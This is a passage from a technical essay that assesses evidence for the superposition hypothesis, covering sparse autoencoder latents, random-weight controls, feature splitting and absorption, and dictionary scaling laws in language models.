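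To measure interpretability, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Earlier studies had often looked only at the texts that activated a unit most strongly, which can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning. Jermyn therefore saw examples from the whole range of activation, divided into intervals, and rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not guess what the typical neuron represented.

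In a larger test, Claude read examples of tokens that activated a latent, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the latent's activation on 540 new tokens. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons.

These differences are large, and they agree with the theory's claim that neurons are the wrong units. But Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working, so they relied partly on whether its latents seemed interpretable. Using interpretability as a guide makes the ratings weaker evidence for the theory, as does choosing a dictionary size because it gives sensible latents. Neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, because nothing in ordinary training encourages them to be sparse.

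The dictionary also captured much of what the layer contributed to the network. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the network kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advised caution about these figures because they expected a long tail of features that each account for very little.

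### Effects on output that training did not use

The strongest evidence in the 2023 paper is how latents affect the network's predictions, which the autoencoder's loss does not measure. Researchers can therefore interpret a latent from the texts that activate it, then check whether its effect on the output fits that interpretation.

In a network with one layer, they can estimate this effect directly. The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If $W$ stands for the layer's output weights and $U$ for the weights that produce the logits, a latent with direction $d_i$ changes the logits by approximately

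$$e_i = U\,W\,d_i$$

for each unit of its activation. The full calculation also includes a normalising step, which Bricken and colleagues approximated. A large positive entry in $e_i$ means that the latent makes the corresponding token more likely.

Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. The vector $e_i$ had a separate group of high values for Arabic characters and the fragments from which the network builds them. When the team set the latent to zero while the network read Arabic, the network predicted Arabic tokens less well. They also gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the latent at its highest observed value. The network then generated Arabic text.

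The researchers would not have found the Arabic latent by examining individual neurons. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic script among the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, and of those texts, one was Arabic and 18 were English. The latent's direction drew on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. A latent for DNA behaved similarly, making sequences such as AGT and GCC more likely.

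Bricken and colleagues said they had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse, so their broader test matters more. In it, they gave Claude the explanations it had written from activations alone and asked which tokens each latent should make more likely. Half of the candidate tokens were those the latent promoted most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons.

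This result is use-novel, since neither the theory nor the autoencoder's training relied on it, and it could easily have turned out otherwise. If latents reflected only patterns in the text and not how the network works, there would be little reason to expect their effects to match their interpretations. However, the researchers could see output effects alongside activations when they inspected latents, so their choice of autoencoder may have favoured latents for which the two agreed.

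The result supports the claim that features correspond to directions, and that the autoencoder finds some directions the network uses. But this is easier to establish with one layer than with many, because the layer's effect on the logits is nearly linear. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this near-linearity made linear features more likely in their network and their findings less certain to hold in deeper ones. The result doesn't show that the network represents more features than it has neurons. Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so a good predictor will make Arabic tokens more likely whenever it reads Arabic. Averaging the activations on Arabic text would probably give a direction with a similar effect, with or without superposition.

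### Networks with random weights

As a control, they also randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the network's weight matrices, which preserved their distribution but destroyed what the network had learned, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as code, and the team found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

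In larger networks, the difference is harder to measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the retitled version of their study of random networks. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens. They also used the models as they were before training.

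For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents, then used them to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent was active. Latents from random networks scored close to those from trained ones, especially in the largest model. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. Latents could fail this test. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, so that even a repeated word produced a different input each time, the scores fell almost to chance.

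A short calculation shows how the sparse structure of text, their explanation mentioned earlier, can survive a layer with random weights. Suppose a token's vector $x$ is a sum of a few features, with directions in the columns of a matrix $D$ and strengths in a sparse vector $z$:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}$$

A layer with random weights $W$ then produces

$$Wx = (WD)z + W(\text{noise})$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse strengths $z$ are the same, so an autoencoder may recover $z$ even though the layer has learned nothing. Their experiments also suggested that random networks with a nonlinear step can make activations sparser than the inputs. They did not settle which effect matters more.

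High average interpretability is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features the network learned. It is also weak evidence that training has packed extra features into the network, since a random network can pass on superposition already in its input. The random-network control does not test whether features are directions. It also does not weaken the evidence from features' effects on the output, because a random network predicts text so badly that its outputs have no sensible interpretation.

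Heap and colleagues themselves found a measure that does distinguish trained networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the latent is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. Average entropy rises from layer to layer in trained networks and tends to stay lower in random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful ideas in chess are not necessarily rare in the way most words are, so the input may help an autoencoder less. Heap and colleagues argue that average interpretability scores cannot establish that autoencoders capture what trained networks have learned, but they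 do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture it.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the network intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In their experiment with artificial data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered less than a tenth of the planted features. The data contained feature directions and superposition by construction, so this result is evidence only against the claim that autoencoders find the features.

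The experiment with planted features is also relevant to the forecast of very rare features. Their frequencies ranged from about three per million examples to about six per hundred, and the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. A language model could well have a feature for a little-known researcher that this kind of autoencoder would miss.

In their experiments on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three kinds of baseline:

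- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, can learn in full.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when latents are active are random. The autoencoder can still learn activation thresholds and the latents' directions.

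The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5 per cent of its training steps, most of one autoencoder's directions had barely moved, yet it already explained 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 per cent at the end of training.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. A separate language model described each latent, then used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. Latents from an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, and those from its soft-frozen version scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

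Two further tests measured how useful the latents were. In probing, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from one or a few latents. In causal editing, researchers try to change one fact in the network's processing without disturbing others. For example, they might transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the network's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The table gives averages over three runs of one design, with about 160 latents active at a time.

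| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The table only partly supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline does as well as the trained autoencoder on every test. Their statistical tests, which cover two designs and three layers in two language models, favour the trained autoencoder in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

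Each editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second, so it would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained autoencoder scores only 0.51, so the small gap there is weak evidence about whether learning matters.

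The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained autoencoder on editing, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starting directions. But a latent doesn't have to be that close to a feature to represent part of it. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the rules allow the latent to become

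$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This latent has a similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent that can reach 0.6 can still learn a lot. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68 with that limit.

Each baseline also trains one half of the autoencoder. Probing depends only on when latents are active, which the frozen-decoder baseline can learn, so its good probing result is not very surprising. Most frozen-encoder latents have low interpretability, which suggests that learning when to be active matters a good deal. Still, even with a frozen encoder, probing scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is a serious warning. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept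 by chance.

One could reply that groups of latents, rather than single ones, represent features. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the best baselines remain within 3 to 8 per cent of trained autoencoders when the classifier uses five latents. They add that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, so this defence would give up much of the method's appeal. They present their findings as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

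None of these baseline comparisons includes the most informative test of 2023, in which Bricken and colleagues predicted a latent's effects from an explanation of when it was active. The editing test instead involves searching for latents that produce a desired change. If latents from a frozen decoder also reached 74 per cent on the 2023 test, the best evidence for the autoencoder would be much weaker.

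### The verdict

Researchers found the interpretable latents they were looking for, but they had not predicted that they would. The 2022 theory implied that a network has directions with clearer meanings than its neurons, but Elhage and colleagues only proposed searching for them and didn't say what result would count as failure. The discovery supports the theory only weakly, because random networks produce latents with similar interpretability scores.

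The match between activations and output effects is also an unanticipated confirmation. Elhage and colleagues did not mention such effects when they discussed dictionary learning, but there is good reason to expect them if networks compute with features, as the theory holds. This match deserves more weight than the interpretability ratings, although it is stronger evidence that feature directions exist and that the autoencoder can find some of them than it is for superposition.

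The forecast that training could produce useful models without superposition was not borne out. The forecast of very rare features remains open. Bricken and colleagues excluded latents active on fewer than one token in a million, and the experiments with planted features suggest that autoencoders would miss most features that rare.

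## Was feature splitting predicted?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and observed feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a broad one. They thought it reflected "something deep about the geometry of superposition". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) described it as a pathological result of training for sparsity.

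### From one latent to many

The standard example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent that seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

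Related latents also had similar directions. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from three dictionaries together, the base64 latents formed one tight cluster and the Arabic latents another. Many other specific contexts also had their own clusters.

The team traced how latents in one dictionary gave rise to those in the next by comparing the activations of each pair on tokens where at least one of the two was active, then linking the pairs that were similar enough. They chose the threshold partly to keep the diagram readable, so the exact number of links means little. In technical writing, three broad latents developed into many narrower ones for particular subjects, and for "the" as opposed to "a". Latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so the diagram was not a tree.

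Many of the narrow latents responded to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in writing about physics. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues wrote that such latents were "not what we expected to find".

### The evenly spaced features of 2022

The main geometric results of Elhage and colleagues concern features that are equally important, equally rare and independent. In a toy network, the directions of such features push each other apart and end up evenly spaced, like the corners of the pentagon described earlier. Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to be less uniform, but said they were far from a full theory of that case.

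*Toy Models of Superposition* did include a few experiments with features that were not independent. If two features always appeared together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions. If it lacked the room, it placed them side by side. With still less room, it merged features $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and no longer represented the difference between them. If two features never appeared together, it tended to give them opposite directions.

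The merging is the closest the 2022 paper comes to predicting feature splitting. If a network with too few dimensions merges related features, an autoencoder with too few latents might do the same, and a larger one might separate them again. But Elhage and colleagues did not extend this idea from networks to dictionaries.

The clusters fit the toy results badly. The latents for base64 letters and base64 digits have similar directions, but they should rarely be active together, because a base64 token usually consists of letters or of digits. If these latents represent features of the network, the toy experiments suggest that their directions should be far apart, perhaps even opposite.

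Bricken and colleagues concluded that their earlier model was "missing something crucial". They proposed that a network also gives features similar directions when they have similar effects on its output. The base64 latents for letters and digits, for example, promote almost the same next tokens. The toy networks could not have shown this because they were trained only to reproduce their inputs, so no two features had the same effect on the output.

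### Fine-grained features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had no size limit. Many of these features are very specific and lie close together. A small dictionary cannot give each feature its own latent, so it covers a whole group with one. A larger dictionary can begin to separate them.

If this is right, researchers do not need to know the correct number of features in advance. A small dictionary gives a rough summary of the network and a large one gives more detail, which would be convenient for studying large models.

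The conjecture could also explain some strange latents in the smallest dictionary, each of which responded to every instance of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. These were puzzling because the network can learn what usually follows a token without using the layer under study, so devoting neurons in that layer to the task seemed unnecessary. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network had learned many features for P in different contexts, which the small dictionary could not separate. In larger dictionaries, they found latents for P in particular contexts, each with different effects on the output.

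This check is useful, but the team found the narrower P latents by searching for them by hand. Single-token latents also appeared in the control with shuffled weights, so a single-token latent does not necessarily represent a group of more specific features.

### Composites

Bricken and colleagues also considered that the word-in-context latents might be artifacts of the autoencoder. The network might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the L1 penalty might push the autoencoder to combine them. In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that this was the more likely explanation of feature splitting.

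A short calculation shows why the penalty favours combinations. Suppose that two features have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. The activation vector is then $a+b$. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each feature sets both to 1, so the total latent activity, which the penalty charges for, is

$$1 + 1 = 2$$

A single composite latent with direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ can rebuild the same vector alone. Its value must equal the length of the vector:

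$$\lVert a+b \rVert = \sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the composite reduces the penalty by 29 per cent. With four perpendicular features, the penalty falls from 4 to 2. Designs that limit the number of active latents, such as TopK, also favour the composite, because it uses one latent instead of two.

Composites use up space in the dictionary, which explains why there are more of them as it grows. An autoencoder needs 150 latents to represent 100 common words and 50 kinds of text separately, but 5,000 to represent every combination. A small dictionary has to keep most of the parts separate, while a large one has room for the combinations that occur most often. A latent for "the" in physics can then replace both a latent for "the" and a latent for physics, which would explain why the diagram was not a tree.

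Composites would also form clusters, even in a network whose own features were evenly spaced. If the directions for "the", mathematics and physics are all perpendicular, the latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share one of their two parts. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. The base64 latents for letters and digits could be close for the same reason. If Till is right, the clusters gave Bricken and colleagues no reason to revise the picture of evenly spaced features.

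Till also warned that a dictionary may use its spare latents for common combinations of features and have none left for rare features. A larger dictionary may not help much, because there are always more combinations, including the same features in different proportions.

### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations account for the original observations, including the similar directions, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

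| Observation | If the network has fine-grained features | If the latents are composites |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries of ever larger size | Splitting ends once every feature has a latent | Splitting continues while there are combinations left |
| Artificial data with a few known, separate features | No splitting | Splitting, if features occur together and there are latents to spare |
| A change in the training objective | Little effect on splitting | A large effect |
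| Influence of a narrow latent on the output | May differ from the combined influence of its parts | Equals the combined influence of its parts |

The last row follows from the formula for output effects in a one-layer network, $e = U\,W\,d$. If a latent's direction $d$ is the sum of two other directions, the latent's effect is the sum of theirs.

Bricken and colleagues showed that narrow latents have different effects. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for theories of gravitation promoted "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". But a composite of "the" and a topic would also promote topic-specific words.

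Bricken and colleagues' better argument is that a network might benefit from having a dedicated feature for the combination. If it represents "the" and physics separately, it can only add the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for words common in physics. A dedicated feature would let it give extra weight to a word that becomes likely only when both are present. They therefore believed that some word-in-context features are real. Narrow latents whose effects clearly differ from the sum of the separate word and context effects would be good evidence for this.

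### Tests with known features

A month after Till's post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders et al., 2024) tested his argument on data with four known features. The features formed two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and each example contained one from each pair. Anders and colleagues trained a toy network to store the features in two dimensions, then trained autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders nearly always learned combinations of features, over a wide range of learning rates and sparsity penalties.

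The researchers were surprised that the result was clearest when the strengths of the two features varied independently. The penalty explains why. The toy network stored the four features as a cross, with one pair on each axis, and the composites lay on the diagonals. For an example with strengths $s$ and $t$, the penalty is $s+t$ with the true features and $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger of $s$ and $t$ with the composites. If both strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the true features and about 0.94 for the composites.

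When 75 per cent of the examples contained only one feature, more of the autoencoders found the true features, but still not reliably. By the same calculation, the true features should now have a lower loss, at about 0.63 against 0.77. The remaining failures may therefore come from imperfect training rather than from the objective.

This experiment shows that composites can arise, but its design made them unusually likely. Two pairs give four features and four combinations, so an autoencoder needs no more latents to represent the combinations than the features. Two sets of ten would give 20 features and 100 combinations. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features when the sets were large.

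A larger artificial test gave a less clear result. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) used data with 256 known features and detected splitting in 5 of 20 runs with 512 latents. The data contained no finer features, so the autoencoders must have produced the splitting. But even with 512 latents, they matched less than 4 per cent of the true features on average, and far too many latents were active at once, so the test is weak evidence about autoencoders that work well.

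Till had suggested testing real networks by adding a penalty that pushes latents towards perpendicular directions. If the network's features are bunched together, this should make reconstruction much worse. One reader of Till's post tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and a reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. The small drop favours composites, but the experiment was quick and informal. In the toy network of Anders and colleagues, this penalty did not help, because the four composites were just as well spaced as the true features.

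### Broad latents with gaps

The composite explanation also implies, as Till mentioned in passing, that a latent for a broad feature should stay inactive in some cases where the feature is plainly present. A composite makes the representation sparser only if the latents for its parts are inactive, so the encoder has to switch them off whenever the composite is on.

Later in 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described such gaps in *A is for Absorption*. A latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S did not respond to the word "short", which had a latent of its own. They called this feature absorption, because the narrow latent responds in place of the broad one.

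Unlike the composites considered so far, absorption needs no extra latent. Let $s$ be the direction for words beginning with S and $t$ a perpendicular direction for the word "short", both of length 1. The word "sand" gives the vector $s$, and "short" gives $s+t$.

| Latent directions | Penalty on "sand" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $t$ | 1 | 2 |
| $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, with the broad latent silent on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |

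Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct both words perfectly, so training favours the one with the gap. A simple encoder can produce the gap by using $s-t$ as the broad latent's weights, which gives 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever the narrow feature occurs only with the broad one.

However the broad latent is interpreted, a researcher who relies on it to detect S-words will miss some of them. A defender of fine-grained features could say that it covers only the S-words that lack their own latents. This explanation would be more convincing for a vague category such as mathematical writing. Beginning with S means the same thing for every word, so there is little reason for a network to represent it differently for "short".

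Absorption is thus a better example of successful prediction than feature splitting, because Till built his explanation to account for splitting and did not use absorption to build it. The forecast was modest, since he described the gaps as part of an invented example and did not suggest looking for them in language models. It also supports a claim about autoencoders rather than superposition.

### Taking latents apart

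If narrow latents are composites, researchers should be able to break them into parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by training a second sparse autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. Many latents were combinations of a few simpler ones, often with clear meanings. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

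This fits Till's explanation well but does not rule out the other. Suppose the network has a separate feature for Einstein and places it near its features for other scientists and other Germans because they have similar effects on the output. A second autoencoder could then find the average direction of each group and describe Einstein as a mixture of those directions. The second autoencoder also has its own sparsity penalty, so the parts it finds are no more certain to be the network's basic features than the original latents were.

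Leask and colleagues also moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace latents that the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved its performance when added, which means they carried information it lacked. Larger dictionaries therefore contain new information as well as finer divisions of existing latents.

### Changing the objective

Splitting also depends on the autoencoder's training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared standard dictionaries, trained to reconstruct a network's activations, with dictionaries trained to preserve its output. In almost all cases, the standard dictionaries' latents were farther from perpendicular, which the paper takes as a sign of more splitting. A dictionary trained to preserve the output should still need any distinctions that affect the output,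 so some splitting probably reflects variation in the activations that has little effect on it.

The number of active latents also matters. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), latents mix correlated features when too few are active, and also mix features when too many are. Till had doubted that any setting would avoid composites, but *Sparse but Wrong* gives a method that finds the right number in toy models. It also reports that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents. If so, some composites in published dictionaries could come from a poorly chosen setting.

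### Could the objective alone have predicted splitting?

The composite calculation uses only the training loss and Pythagoras's theorem, so anyone could have done it in 2022. It also has a general form. For any two latents with directions of length 1 and positive values $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$\lVert f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 \rVert \le f_1 + f_2$$

The left side is the penalty for using one latent that points in the direction of the activation vector, and the right side is the penalty for using two. They are equal only if the two latents have the same direction. So whenever two latents with different directions represent an activation vector, a new latent for that vector would reduce the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

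*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to show that, with enough latents, an ideal solution gives every activation vector its own latent. Dorrell credits the result to 2008 work by Francis Bach and colleagues, long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Splitting can stop earlier if many vectors lie in the same direction from a central point, or so close to that point that encoding them is not worth the penalty. In one small experiment with data on a four-armed cross, a dictionary of 30 latents used only four.

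This is a problem for the conjecture about true features. Bricken and colleagues defined these as the features that an unlimited dictionary would return, but such a dictionary would return something close to a list of the training data, so this limit cannot define the network's features. Their largest dictionary was far from the limit, with one latent for about every 61,000 activation vectors in its training set, so its latents could still be meaningful.

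Dorrell also shows that an ideal dictionary cannot contain both a broad feature and a narrower one that occurs only with it, such as "dog" and "labrador", unless their directions are identical. Splitting removes the conflict by giving each breed its own latent, and absorption removes it by restricting the "dog" latent to dogs other than labradors. A missing general "dog" latent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

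The proof concerns an ideal form of dictionary learning, whereas a real autoencoder has a simple encoder and imperfect training. Dorrell therefore checked an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Among the roughly 14 million pairs formed from 3,700 latents, none broke the rule derived from the ideal case. When he applied the same autoencoder to other layers, or to French, German or computer code, some pairs broke it, so not every set of latents satisfies the rule.

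None of these arguments depends on superposition. The composite calculation uses two features with perpendicular directions, so there is no shortage of dimensions. Splitting should therefore appear even in a network with as many neurons as features, if some features occur together and the dictionary has spare latents. It could also appear in a random network, because words appear in different contexts in the text itself. Training dictionaries of increasing size on random networks would show how much splitting is left for the theory to explain.

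Splitting might still reveal something about networks if some features are continuous ranges instead of single directions, as Bricken and colleagues suggested they could be. A dictionary could keep dividing such a range as it grew. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites such a case, in which latents divide a curved representation used for counting. But endless splitting follows from the objective anyway, so researchers need other evidence to identify a continuous feature.

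### The verdict

Elhage and colleagues did not predict feature splitting. The fact that larger dictionaries contain narrower latents agrees with their 2022 theory, because a dictionary with fewer latents than the network has features must merge some features or leave them out. But this agreement is almost no evidence for the theory. Most methods that sort data into groups produce narrower groups when set to produce more of them, and the training objective leads to splitting whether or not the network uses superposition.

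The clusters of similar latents did not follow from the picture of evenly spaced features, so Bricken and colleagues accommodated them by adding the idea that features with similar effects have similar directions. This may be true, but composites produce the same clusters without it, and later evidence favours composites as the explanation for much of the splitting. The word-in-context latents were not predicted either, since they surprised the people who found them, although some may represent real features that help the network make sharper predictions.

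## Did larger dictionaries yield numerical predictions?

At the end of their 2023 study of a one-layer network, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were "quite hopeful" that sparse autoencoders or similar methods would work on frontier models, the most capable language models of the day. But they thought the autoencoder could take more compute to train than the language model itself. A dictionary with 100 latents for every neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons has a million latents, and its autoencoder has about 20 billion weights. Since many features are probably rare, the autoencoder might also have to process a large part of the language model's training text.

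This was a hope, because they did not say what would count as working and already had encouraging preliminary results. But they also asked for scaling laws, formulas that relate the size of a training run to its results. A scaling law predicts a number for a run that nobody has done yet, so doing that run can show that the law is wrong.

### What the 2024 dictionaries covered

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations of the model's middle layer. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 65 per cent were dead and about 12 million were live.

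Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the number of dead latents. A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 with only 7 per cent dead. They started each latent with matching encoder and decoder weights, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in their tests. A large number of dead latents therefore doesn't show that there are no more features to find.

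The largest Claude dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. To find such latents, they gave the model a name and had Claude explain the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any explanation was mainly about the thing named.

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found. The lack of features for some boroughs is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a network can know about something without having a separate feature for it. As they point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

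### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues then looked at which concepts had latents of their own. They chose chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and very rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

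$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | Frequency given by the rule, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

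Templeton and colleagues found the rule by comparing curves they already had, so it is a fit to existing results. They could also choose how to measure dictionary size, and the choice matters. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, total latents rise 32-fold but live ones only about 11-fold. Counting live latents is the sensible choice, since dead ones represent nothing, but nobody had committed to it beforehand. Bricken and colleagues had already expected rare features to require more data, so it was no surprise that rare concepts were harder to find.

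The statement about a billion latents is a forecast because it gives a number that could turn out to be wrong, and Templeton and colleagues published it when their largest dictionary was about 80 times too small to test it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple argument for the fitted rule. Suppose that feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of the activations, always at strength 1. Without a latent for it, the autoencoder has an error of 1 whenever the feature is present. With one, it pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore reduces the average loss by

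$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

An ideal dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most common features. If feature frequencies also follow Zipf's law, by which the millionth most common item is a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth, the rarest feature covered has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues had mentioned Zipf's law as a possible explanation.

This argument does not rely on superposition, and Michaud and colleagues even assume that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Any method that describes text with a limited list of entries would do well to give them to common things first, so the rule is almost as likely if the superposition hypothesis is false. It is also unclear whether the model's training or the autoencoder's is responsible. The autoencoders learned from text much like the model's own, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the model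 never formed a feature for it or because the autoencoder saw it too rarely. Training an autoencoder on text in which some rare concepts appear more often would help to distinguish these explanations.

The forecast could be too high or too low. In one of their simulations, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency is inversely proportional to rank to the power of 1.5, a steeper decline than Zipf's law. Under that assumption, starting from 83 appearances per billion at 12 million latents, about 230 million latents would be enough to reach one per billion. If autoencoders spend many latents on variations of common features, the number needed could be far more than a billion.

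A test would also need a larger sample to identify dead latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens has a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent that responded only to that concept would almost always count as dead.

The rule could be tested on a smaller scale with existing dictionaries. The GPT-4 dictionary has about 15 million live latents, so a concept should have an even chance of having a latent if it appears slightly below 67 times per billion tokens. Gao and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries in other ways, and Michaud and colleagues cite the rule without testing it. Neither study tests the billion-latent forecast, nor does the 2026 work on scaling across layers discussed later.

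### Predicting the loss

Templeton and colleagues had more success with the training loss. The compute needed for a run is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. They trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two and found the lowest loss for each amount of compute. This loss fell approximately as a power law, which is easy to extrapolate because it forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed power laws.

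They used these results to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent run and extended a similar trend to choose learning rates for the larger runs. The larger dictionaries reached lower losses, as the scaling laws had predicted. Gao and colleagues also found the best learning rates on small autoencoders and extrapolated them to large ones.

Gao and colleagues' formula includes both the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once, $k$. With 50 active latents, it reduces to

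$$L \approx 1.68\,n^{-0.18} + 0.19$$

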